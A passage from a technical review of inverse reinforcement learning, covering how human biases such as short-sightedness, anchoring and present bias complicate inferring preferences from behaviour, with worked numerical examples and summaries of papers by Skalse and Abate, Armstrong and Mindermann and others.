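| 6 | 0.641 | 0.497 | stays | 0.641 to 0.656 |

The learner now estimates the value at 0.648 and calculates an error of at most 0.008, but the actual error is 0.148. With more gambles, the estimate converges to 0.646, where w(p) equals 0.5. The true value dropped out of the search range at the third gamble, when the person stayed, and no later gamble can bring it back.

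The size of the error varies with the state. The learner estimates a state worth 0.1 at 0.03 and one worth 0.9 at 0.99, but estimates one worth about 0.34 correctly. The states stay in the correct order, because w(p) rises with p, but the distances between them are wrong. These errors can lead to wrong choices even when the decision involves no chance. Suppose the learner can put the person in the state worth 0.5 now, or in the best state after five steps that are worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed option is worth 0.59. The learner estimates the first option at 0.646 and picks it, although the person would be better off waiting.

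The learner cannot detect the bias from the answers, because an optimal person who values the state at 0.646 would give exactly the same ones. Repeating the gambles would therefore only confirm the estimate.

### Why short-sightedness doesn't affect the bonus search

In the search with bonuses, the person chooses between staying in a state and moving permanently to a reference state worth zero. Amin and colleagues prove their theorem for an optimal person and don't discuss biased ones. But their environment still gives the right answer for a wide range of biases, because the person never has to trade a reward now against a different reward later.

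Call the person's own reward plus the bonus x. Someone who stays gets x at every step, and someone who leaves gets 0 at every step. Suppose the person gives a reward t steps away some weight D(t), which is never negative. Over any horizon, staying is then worth

x × (D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + ...),

and leaving is worth 0. The sum in brackets is positive unless the person ignores the future altogether, so staying is better exactly when x is positive. If x is 0.05, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 values staying at 0.5 in total, and one who looks only three steps ahead values it at 0.15. Both stay. A hyperbolic discounter has different weights again and makes the same choice.

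Hyperbolic discounters also tend to change their minds, for example by planning to leave tomorrow and then putting it off again. They have no reason to do so here, because if x is negative, every further step in the state makes things worse, and leaving now is better than leaving later under any of these weights. Even someone who judges an experience only by its best moment would answer correctly, because all the moments are the same.

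The same argument applies to Amin and Singh's contests between pairs of states. It also applies to discounting in their gambles, since each gamble ends in a constant stream. Distorted probabilities, however, make the gambles fail.

Other departures from the model do break the bonus search. The table shows what the learner would conclude about a state that is really worth 0.3.

| What the person is like | Learner's estimate |
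|---|---|
| Discounts the future in any of the ways above | 0.3 |
| Counts penalties double | 0.15 |
| Finds staying put 0.1 per step better than it is | 0.4 |
| Pays a one-off cost of 0.5 to move, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Pays the same cost, with a discount factor of 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Thinks that leaving has a 1 in 5 chance of trapping them in a state worth −1 | 0.5 |

Calling the extra 0.1 in the third row a mistake is a normative assumption, since the person may like staying put. Patience matters again because the person now compares a one-time penalty for moving with a stream of rewards. The proof avoids this by letting rewards depend only on states, not on moves between them.

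The method also relies on states having no consequences beyond their rewards. A smoker gets the pleasure now and the harm decades later, and a learner can't turn these into a constant stream of reward by changing which states the smoker can move to. And since the search doesn't measure patience, the learner could know exactly how much someone likes two restaurants and still wrongly predict which one they will walk to.

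### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a model of behaviour a learner can tolerate when it sees a person's complete policy in one environment. They use two tests of whether the inferred reward is good enough. The looser test requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in that environment, and the stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

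| The learner assumes that the person is | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the best action in each state is still the most likely | wrong noise level only |
| Boltzmann-rational and allowing for their own future errors | no simple description | wrong noise level only |

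A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can cope with a mild bias. Suppose someone would choose the better of two restaurants 90% of the time if they weren't short-sighted, and their short-sightedness lowers this to 55%. The learner still concludes that this restaurant is better, but badly underestimates by how much. If short-sightedness lowered the figure to 45%, the learner would conclude that the other restaurant is better.

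Passing the looser test is of limited use to a learner that chooses environments. Its inferred reward should also work in other environments, so the size of the reward differences between options matters. If the better restaurant moves another ten minutes away, deciding whether the walk is worthwhile requires an estimate of how much better that restaurant is.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of these three models is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the maximum. A slightly wrong discount factor can put the inferred reward at least about 0.5 away from the true one. The proof uses pairs of rewards that produce identical behaviour under one discount factor but are the maximum distance apart under another. Any reward the learner infers from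 that behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

This is consistent with the result for the bonus search, because Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on moves between states, like the one-off cost in the table above. Their problematic pairs differ by the undetectable changes built from Φ. Restricting rewards to states alone rules out most of these changes, and their theorem shows how much of the bonus search's robustness comes from that restriction.

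The theorems also describe worst cases over every possible reward. Skalse and Abate show in another theorem that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead the algorithm to infer a completely wrong reward. Their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything. Someone who barely prefers one restaurant behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers the other, so the slightest error in the policy can make the algorithm mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely and suggest excluding them. So the results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a slightly wrong model usually does much harm.

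In an appendix, Villin and colleagues give a guarantee for a person who departs from their model. It assumes that the person acts in every available environment as if they had some other reward, close to their true one. The loss from acting on the learner's estimate is then limited by the sum of two terms. The first is the usual term, which shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is proportional to the largest loss from the person's own behaviour in any of the environments. More demonstrations don't reduce this second term, so the learner may still end up doing about as badly as the person.

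For example, the learner may assume the wrong noise level. A person who is noisier than the learner assumes acts like someone with smaller rewards. The limit on the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as high when the noise level is wrong by 50% as when it is wrong by 10%.

However, the proof covers only cases where the person's true reward and the reward they appear to have differ by at most 1/R, where R depends on the noise level and the length of the trajectories. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, R is 202,000, so the two rewards can differ by at most about 0.000005. In the gamble search, they differed by 0.146.

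More basically, many biases fail the condition because no single reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment. For example, a dislike of walking explains the short-sighted diner's usual choice, but not the switch when both restaurants move further away. The guarantee therefore does not cover people whose biases show up when the environment changes.

### Can a bias make someone easier to read?

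In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew about a person's bias with learners that didn't. They simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. For instance, shrinking the discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. The researchers tested eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, each at various strengths.

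The tests used 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew the exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias had some strength at which they made the person more informative than a rational person. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, which changes how gains and losses feel. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the person less informative. The statistical comparison used the best strength for each kind of bias.

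One of their grid examples shows how a bias can help reveal a person's preferences. There is a large reward on the far side of a hole and a small one nearby, which may be worth 1 or nothing. A rational person walks around the hole to the large reward either way, so an observer can't tell what the small one is worth to them. A person who looks only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can infer its value from their path.

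The effect was large in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward was. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. The learner initially gave each reward a probability of 25%. The probability it gave the true reward rose to a geometric average of about 50% after it watched the three-step driver, but stayed at 25% after it watched the seven-step driver.

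A learner with the wrong model may also pass over useful environments. If it assumes that the person is rational, it will predict that the grid with the hole reveals nothing about the small reward, and will choose a different environment.

When the learner treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In the grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead can't see the large reward and heads for the small one. The learner assumes the person considered both and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

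The learner's model of the person didn't have to be perfect, though. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, perhaps because Chan and colleagues averaged over a limited set of rewards instead of looking for the worst one. But Chan and colleagues only simulated people, and a learner that watches real people isn't given a list of their possible biases.

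### What fitting the noise level can and can't fix

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate how noisy the person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave simulated people four known rewards to pursue and used the results to fit the model's rationality parameter, which is higher for people who choose more reliably. They then tried to infer an unknown reward from five demonstrations.

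Fitting the parameter instead of using a fixed default reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who care mostly about the best moment, but made little difference for optimists and pessimists. A short-sighted person looked about equally noisy whatever their reward was, so the fitted value carried over to the unknown reward. An optimist's apparent noise varied with the reward, and when the optimism was strong, the model did not fit well under any reward. In all three cases, a learner that knew the actual bias often did much better.

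Overestimating someone's rationality does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option worth 0.5 less than the best one. With a rationality parameter of 1, the model gives this choice a probability of at most 61% under the true reward. With a parameter of 10, the probability is at most 0.7%, so a single mistake is enough to make the learner nearly rule out the true reward. If the person is in fact optimal, a low parameter makes the learner slower to commit, but the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other.

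Fitting the noise level protects the learner from overconfidence, but it doesn't correct the direction of the error. Skalse and Abate's results imply that if any reward is possible and the learner sees the whole policy, changing the noise level only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The improvement that Ghosal and colleagues found came from cases with few demonstrations, where being less confident helps.

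The parameter also affects what the learner decides to observe. Ghosal and colleagues let a learner choose between demonstrations, comparisons of two routes and a chance for the person to stop the robot. In one test, the simulated person was very unreliable at demonstrations and very reliable at comparisons. A learner that used the same default value for every type of feedback requested the wrong type, and using the right values only to interpret the answers didn't make up for this. Something similar could happen when a learner chooses environments, if people make more mistakes in some than in others.

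In a study with seven people, fitting also helped with demonstrations, which the researchers made difficult with slippery controls. Fitting made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. But as in Tung and colleagues' study, the participants pursued assigned goals, and they may be less careful, or biased in other ways, when pursuing their own.

### When people misunderstand the environment

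Designing new environments creates a further problem, because people may misunderstand them. People usually know how their own kitchen or commute works, but an informative environment may have walls in new places or objects with unusual weights. If someone misunderstands it, the learner will interpret their plan using dynamics that the person didn't have in mind, which is one of the errors that Skalse and Abate's models are not robust to.

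In the bonus search, only some of the person's mistaken beliefs lead the learner to a wrong answer. If the person thinks the exit often fails, they still try it whenever staying is unpleasant, so the learner's answer is right. But if they think the exit might lead somewhere bad, they put up with a worse state than they need to, and the learner overestimates how much they like that state, as in the last row of the earlier table.

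Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how beliefs about an environment affect people's feedback. They recruited 211 people, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University, to help an elf plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. Half the participants saw ground that looked like dry grass, and the rest saw ground that looked like ice. The researchers then told each participant, at random, that the ground was either stable or slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf walk, so participants couldn't check whether the description was true.

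Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three games by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route to correct it, or placing obstacles to make the elf plan again. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground and for stable ground.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Ground looked like grass | Ground looked like ice |
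|---|---|---|
| Being told that the ground was stable, on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| One standard deviation more perceived risk, on caution in the feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| Being told that the ground was stable, on caution, by way of perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Being told that the ground was stable, on caution, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

A few lines of text changed people's feedback by about one standard deviation (the sum of the last two rows), although what they were supposed to want hadn't changed. The researchers found no significant differences between the three games, so switching the type of feedback, for example from corrections to comparisons, probably wouldn't solve the problem.

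It is less clear how much of this effect came from beliefs. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the perceived risk, so the link between perceived risk and feedback is a correlation. In the icy version, about two thirds of the effect didn't pass through the risk rating. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, or a single question may have measured their beliefs poorly. The instructions were also blunter than most real misunderstandings.

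The settings Shaheen and colleagues used suggest what a reward-learning algorithm would infer from the feedback, though they didn't run one. They calculated the best routes with a penalty of 1 point for each step and 100 points for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, a tile next to a hole carried a one in three chance of slipping into it. Someone who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects to lose about 33 points on every such tile and will accept a long detour to avoid it. If the ground is stable, an algorithm that assumes the person knows this can explain the detour only by a strong dislike of those tiles. It would then avoid them on the person's behalf even where they are safe.

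People might correct their beliefs by watching what happens, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never allow the action that would prove them wrong. Explaining the environment first may work better. A few lines of false text distorted people's feedback, and the same lines could have corrected it where they were true, though they changed perceived risk less when the ground looked like ice. A learner could also ask people to predict what will happen in a new environment before it treats their choices there as evidence of what they want.

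## Can any set of environments separate bias from preference without assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no set of environments is enough to work out a person's biases and preferences together without assumptions about how the person chooses. This holds even for a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. But making assumptions also carries a risk, because a learner that assumes the wrong bias, or that the person has none, can become confident in the wrong reward.

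In the paper's framework, a planner p and a reward function R explain someone's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Computer scientists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems, because they show that no method can succeed without some assumption about the problem.

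### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Suppose someone can be at home or in a bar, and in either place they can stay or move to the other. At home they always leave for the bar, and in the bar they always stay. They may like the bar, or they may prefer to be at home but can't resist the bar. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three more explanations, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward for leaving home or staying in the bar | Reward for staying at home or leaving the bar | What a helper that maximises this reward would do |
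|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | take the person to the bar and keep them there |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | keep the person at home |

Three explanations predict a person's behaviour perfectly. In the first, the person follows a routine and has no preferences. In the second, they want only to do what they already do. In the third, they always choose the action they hate most. Nobody would believe any of these about a real person, but we can construct the same three for any policy.

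A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which does with a reward R what p would do with −R. If p and R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, an agent that minimises −R behaves like one that maximises R.

### From one environment to all of them

Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for a single environment, but it extends easily to many. Suppose the planner takes the environment M as a second input, and the person follows policy π_M in each M. The indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, now returns π_M in each environment, so it fits the person's behaviour everywhere with any reward function. The sign-flipped explanation also fits everywhere, because −p(−R, M) = p(R, M) for every M.

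The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need more care, because a reward for doing what the person did may have to change between environments. For example, the person may go to the bar when it is close but stay at home when it is further away. We can treat all the environments as one large environment, in which each state also records which map the person is on, and the original theorem then applies directly. If the reward has to be the same on every map, these two pairs can fail, but the indifferent and sign-flipped pairs don't.

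Choosing the environments adaptively does not help the learner separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every environment. It changes which behaviour the learner sees first, but each observation still multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its initial value.

The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which picks the environment with the largest regret, could even keep picking an environment that provides no new information. Suppose a person always chooses a restaurant over staying home, which is worth 0. The learner assigns equal probability to two explanations. Either the restaurant is worth 1 and the person chooses well, or it is worth −1 and the person always picks the worst option. The expected value of the restaurant is then 0, the same as staying home. Given the correct explanation, the learner would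 get 1 in the first case by choosing the restaurant and 0 in the second by staying home. The regret is therefore 0.5 on average, and it stays at 0.5 however often the person goes out. If these were the only two explanations left, a rule based on information gain would correctly score this and every other environment at zero.

The ambiguity matters less if we only want to predict behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that economists fitted to behaviour under very high taxes on new cars. The economists used it to simulate a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel, and found that most citizens would be better off. If we flip the signs of everyone's planner and reward, the model predicts the same purchases under every tax, but the reform now makes most citizens worse off.

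### How costly could a mistake be?

A learner that acts on the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied an agent that sees a distorted version of its true reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They proved that if any distortion is possible, for every policy there is some true reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people by treating biased behaviour as a distorted version of optimal behaviour.

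The proof pairs each reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its mirror image 1 − R. Over ten steps, a policy that collects 8 under R collects 2 under the mirror image. Suppose the best policy collects 9 under R and the worst collects 1. The best total under the mirror image is then also 9. The policy that collects 8 falls short of the best total by 1 if R is the true reward, and by 7 if the mirror image is. For any policy, these two shortfalls add up to 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more, which is half of the largest possible shortfall.

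The best a cautious learner can do is hedge. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, where the learner doesn't know which is which. The safest policy is to alternate between them, which always loses half the value the learner could have had.

This is a worst case, which includes the possibility that people who seek out food and company dislike both. No one acts as if that were likely, but watching people can't rule it out, so a learner that dismisses it must be relying on an assumption that didn't come from its observations. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is can't alone establish what ought to be.

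### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this rule doesn't eliminate the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived and the rule normally overcomes no-free-lunch theorems.

Simplicity here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Some program is the shortest that produces a planner and reward fitting the person's behaviour. Running that planner on that reward gives the person's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and follows the policy, or into the greedy planner's reward, which is 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. So each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the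 shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

But that doesn't make a degenerate pair shorter than the sensible explanation. A common way to formalise Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of program. If the extra lines take ten bits, the explanation they were added to is still about a thousand times more probable than the degenerate pair. The razor gives a degenerate pair the higher probability only if the sensible explanation is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but this part of their argument is a conjecture.

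One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

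These reasons show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. The behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might well contain something like the person's preferences and biases, since those helped to produce it. One could make a similar argument against physics, where "the law is that these events happen" fits every observation, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. On the other hand, the shortest program might simulate a brain without any part we could label as the reward. The learner would then need extra information to separate preferences from biases. Neither possibility has been proved.

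The sign-flipped explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture. A program that searches for the action with the highest value can differ by a single symbol from one that searches for the lowest, and changing the sign of the reward also takes very little code. So even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, the sign-flipped one is about as short.

The argument also depends on the programming language. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the true planner and reward and every rival is enormous, but they would have to know the true planner and reward already. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward or flipping the signs of both, add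 only a few bits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so their results are conditional on this requirement.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for slow programs seems to count against the greedy pair, whose planner reruns the person's whole policy for every action it compares, but not against the indifferent pair, whose planner runs the policy only once. Penalising only complicated rewards will favour the indifferent pair, because its reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complicated planners will favour the greedy pair.

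### Two restrictions that work better together

The learner may need only a weak assumption. It could assume that the planner is one short rule that works from the same reward in every environment, or that the person chooses well in a few known cases, such as simple choices without distractions. The table shows how each assumption affects the explanations so far.

| Explanation | One short rule and one reward for every environment | Person chooses well in some known cases |
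|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | ruled out, unless the behaviour itself follows a short rule | still fits |
| Greedy planner, reward for what the person did | ruled out once the person acts differently in the same state | still fits |
| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | ruled out in the same way | ruled out |
| Sensible explanation with both signs flipped | still fits | ruled out |

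The indifferent planner fails the first test because it has to contain a record of what the person does in every environment. It passes the second because every choice is good when all options are worth zero. The sign-flipped explanation passes the first test, since its planner is as short and uniform as the original, but it fails the second because it has the person choosing as badly as possible even when the learner knows they choose well.

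The learner can infer little from known cases alone, because a planner could choose well in those cases and follow a fixed routine everywhere else, which would leave the rest of the reward undetermined. Everitt and colleagues found something similar for distorted rewards. They assumed that an agent could trust the rewards it saw in some states, and that at most two of the others were false. If ten states were in doubt, the agent could still lose 0.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, because the trustworthy states gave no information about which of the others were false.

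A bonus or penalty can serve as a known case. In the binary search of Amin and colleagues, a person who values a state at 0.3 leaves it when the learner attaches a penalty of 0.5. Under the sign-flipped explanation, the person values the state at −0.3 and always picks the worst option. The penalty lowers the state's value to −0.8, so they would stay. Leaving therefore rules out this explanation, but only if the learner knows that the person dislikes the penalty, because someone who enjoyed it and always picked the worst option would also leave.

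Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob could beat her only with an unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Turning Bob's cards face up would be a good choice of environment for telling them apart. When his hand is weaker, she will call if she wants money and fold if she wants to flatter him. But that inference assumes that she chooses well once she knows the cards.

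### When is an influence on a choice a mistake?

Even with both restrictions, some of the remaining explanations disagree about which influences are errors. Armstrong's favourite example is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. In a well-known experiment, people considered whether they would buy some goods at a price set by the last digits of their social security number, and then named the price they would actually pay. People with higher digits named higher prices.

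In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares this with two other ways to change what people will pay for chocolate. In one, the seller is either polite or very rude. In the other, the chocolate is either delicious or disgusting. All three cases have the same form, since one detail differs and the price changes with it. Almost everyone calls the original case a bias and the effect of taste a preference. People disagree about the effect of rudeness, because it doesn't change the chocolate but a buyer may reasonably not want to reward it.

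Armstrong shows how many explanations can hide behind a few prices in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*. A person bids in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which removes any reason to bid more or less than they think the chocolate is worth. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 and describes milk chocolate as sweet or dark chocolate as sour. The person bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20. Each of these explanations predicts all four bids:

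| Preferred chocolate | Effect of the number | Effect of the words "sweet" and "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | bias | none |
| Milk | taste: they enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard | none |
| Dark | bias | bias |
| Dark | taste | bias |

Two more explanations treat the effect of the words as a real change in how much the person enjoys the chocolate. The learner therefore needs about 2.6 more bits of information to pick one of the six explanations. In this example, the learner can't tell which chocolate the person likes better.

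A different experiment could help, in which the learner lets the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys matching the number would choose 0, to get the same enjoyment at a lower price. Someone who knows that numbers bias them might choose 30 or 40, whichever they would have bid anyway, and someone who is unaware of the bias might choose at random. If the bidder picks 40, they probably don't enjoy matching the number.

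But one can rescue it by adding another taste, for choosing numbers close to one's true valuation. This seems far-fetched to us because we assume that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and either see through anchoring or think the number is irrelevant. Armstrong accepts that these assumptions are true of people. But the learner can't get them from the bids, and without them the experiment can't show whether anchoring is a bias or a preference. Similarly, making smokers order their cigarettes a week ahead reveals a wish to quit only if we assume that the earlier choice is closer to what they want.

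Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish them. Economists who study framing explicitly make a normative assumption when they decide that a feature of the presentation doesn't change what the options are worth.

Even the agreement about anchoring can be challenged. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who aren't sure how much they value something but can tell whether it is better or worse than some reference point. They learn from this comparison as a Bayesian would. The model reproduces several supposed biases, including "coherent arbitrariness", the pattern behind the social security experiment, in which people's valuations start from an arbitrary number but are then consistent with one another. If this account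 is right, the number's influence may be part of a reasonable attempt to work out what the chocolate is worth, rather than a taste or a mistake.

A learner that chooses situations also has to judge its own influence on the person. If an advert makes someone buy a product, they may have discovered that they like it, or the advert may have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that assigns even a small probability to discovery may expect to gain by giving people new wants that are very easy to satisfy.

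### How cheap are the assumptions?

People mostly agree in how they interpret one another. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong points out that nearly everyone would take a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch to be angry, and would expect someone drunk to be worse at carrying out long-term plans. He attributes this agreement to people using similar mental machinery to judge themselves and others. This suggests the normative assumption that people's judgements of each other's preferences and rationality are evidence about both.

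The agreement doesn't refute the theorem, because no one reached that agreement by observation alone. But it suggests that most of the missing information already exists in people's minds and writing. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong proposes that if a machine understood human concepts, telling it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true might be enough.

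Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful and a gloomy scenario for teaching an algorithm about bias with labelled examples. In the hopeful scenario, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the algorithm generalises from them well enough to understand what psychologists and novelists have written about everything else. In the gloomy scenario, the labels don't generalise because biases have too little in common. Formally, anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias. An algorithm with the wrong categories would treat a psychology paper as just another human action, and wouldn't learn from it which behaviour is a mistake. Making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures.

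The theorem doesn't settle which version is closer to the truth, and the three chocolate examples give some support to both. A few labels would cover the number and the taste, but a learner that had seen only those two would have little basis for judging the case of the rude seller.

Asking people directly also requires assumptions. *Normative assumptions* considers the rule that people's stated regrets are accurate, and then the broader rule of trusting whatever they say about their values. But people lie, and they can be biased about themselves. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated views, and where the two differ, at least one must reflect a bias. Under the theorem, though, approval is another kind of behaviour, so a planner can produce any pattern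 of approvals from any reward. The comparison helps once we assume that people act and approve based on the same preferences. Martin expected that the learner would still need some labelled examples of bias.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In *Anchoring vs taste*, Armstrong imagines someone who will pay either £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar, depending in one case on whether a wheel in a film stopped at £0.01 or £100, and in the other on whether the bar contains nuts. One part of this person lists the considerations that matter, and another sets the price. The list includes the nuts but not the wheel, although the wheel still affects the price. If we assume that only the listed considerations bear on the person's reward, the wheel's effect on the price is a bias and the nuts' effect is a taste.

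Armstrong then describes a second agent that behaves identically but whose list includes the wheel and not the nuts. By the same assumption, this agent has a taste for prices near the wheel's number and an irrational bias about nuts. No choice of film or chocolate bar would tell the two agents apart. We could tell them apart by looking inside them if we could recognise the list, but that is much harder in a brain than in a diagram.

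## How should environments be chosen when the form of the bias is known?

A learner can assume that the bias has a particular form and leave only its strength unknown. Suppose someone takes €10 today over €11 tomorrow. They may be present-biased. The usual model of present bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, multiplies the value of a payoff t days away by βδᵗ, where δ is ordinary patience and β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, €11 tomorrow is worth €7.62 to them today. Or they may be steadily impatient, with no extra penalty (β = 1) and δ = 0.9, which makes €11 tomorrow worth €9.90. Both values are below €10, so either explanation fits their choice.

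If both payments are delayed by 100 days, the penalty β applies to both and cancels out. The present-biased person compares €10 with 0.99 × €11, or €10.89, and switches to the larger sum. The impatient person compares €10 with €9.90, as before, and doesn't switch.

Suppose the learner initially considers the two explanations equally likely, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty, and people make the wrong choice 10% of the time. After the delayed choice, one explanation has a probability of 90%. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the choice yields 0.53 bits of information. Repeating the original choice yields none, because both people take the €10 nine times out of ten. A second delayed choice with the same result raises the probability from 90% to 98.8%.

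But the 10% error rate is also an assumption about the person. Evans and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, under which people err more often when less is at stake. The stakes depend on the options' discounted values at the moment of choice. For the impatient person, €10 in 100 days is worth less than a tenth of a cent today, so they choose almost at random. The table shows how many bits of information each choice provides, with the Boltzmann rule's rationality parameter set to 1.

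| Assumption about errors | Same choice again | Both payments one day later | Both 100 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors, whatever the stakes | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Boltzmann, €10 or €11 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Boltzmann, €100 or €110 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Under the Boltzmann rule with small sums, the learner does best to repeat the original choice, because the present-biased person takes the €10 today 92% of the time, while the impatient person is nearly indifferent and takes it 52% of the time. A learner that doesn't know how people err should offer the larger sums and delay them by a day, which works well under both rules.

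These choices can reveal β and δ, but not which of them is a mistake. Treating β as a bias and δ as part of what the person wants is a normative assumption.

### Treating the bias as a nuisance

The sums of money were known, so the learner only had to learn the bias. Usually the goal is to learn the reward, and the bias is what statisticians call a nuisance parameter, an unknown that isn't of interest itself but must be accounted for.

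The learner can keep a joint belief, which gives a probability to every pair of a reward R and a bias b. After watching someone in environments T₁, T₂ and so on, it updates this belief much as ED-BIRL does:

P(R, b | data) ∝ P(R, b) × ∏ᵢ ∏₍ₛ,ₐ₎ π(a | s; R, b, Tᵢ).

To find the probability of a reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. The information it can expect from an environment splits into two parts:

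I(R, b; behaviour) = I(R; behaviour) + I(b; behaviour | R).

The information that a person's behaviour will give about their reward and bias together is the sum of two parts. The first is what the behaviour will show about the reward while the bias is still uncertain, and the second is what it would show about the bias if the reward were known. A learner used only to infer the reward should choose the environment where the first part is largest, even if another environment has a larger total.

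Suppose a meal at one restaurant is worth 10 to someone, and a meal at another is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11. The person chooses without errors and has a δ of 0.99, and β is equally likely to be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The learner can offer a choice of meals or ask for the smallest sum tomorrow that the person would accept instead of €10 today.

| Choice or question | Bits about the restaurant | Bits about the bias | Total |
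|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre restaurant tonight or the other tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
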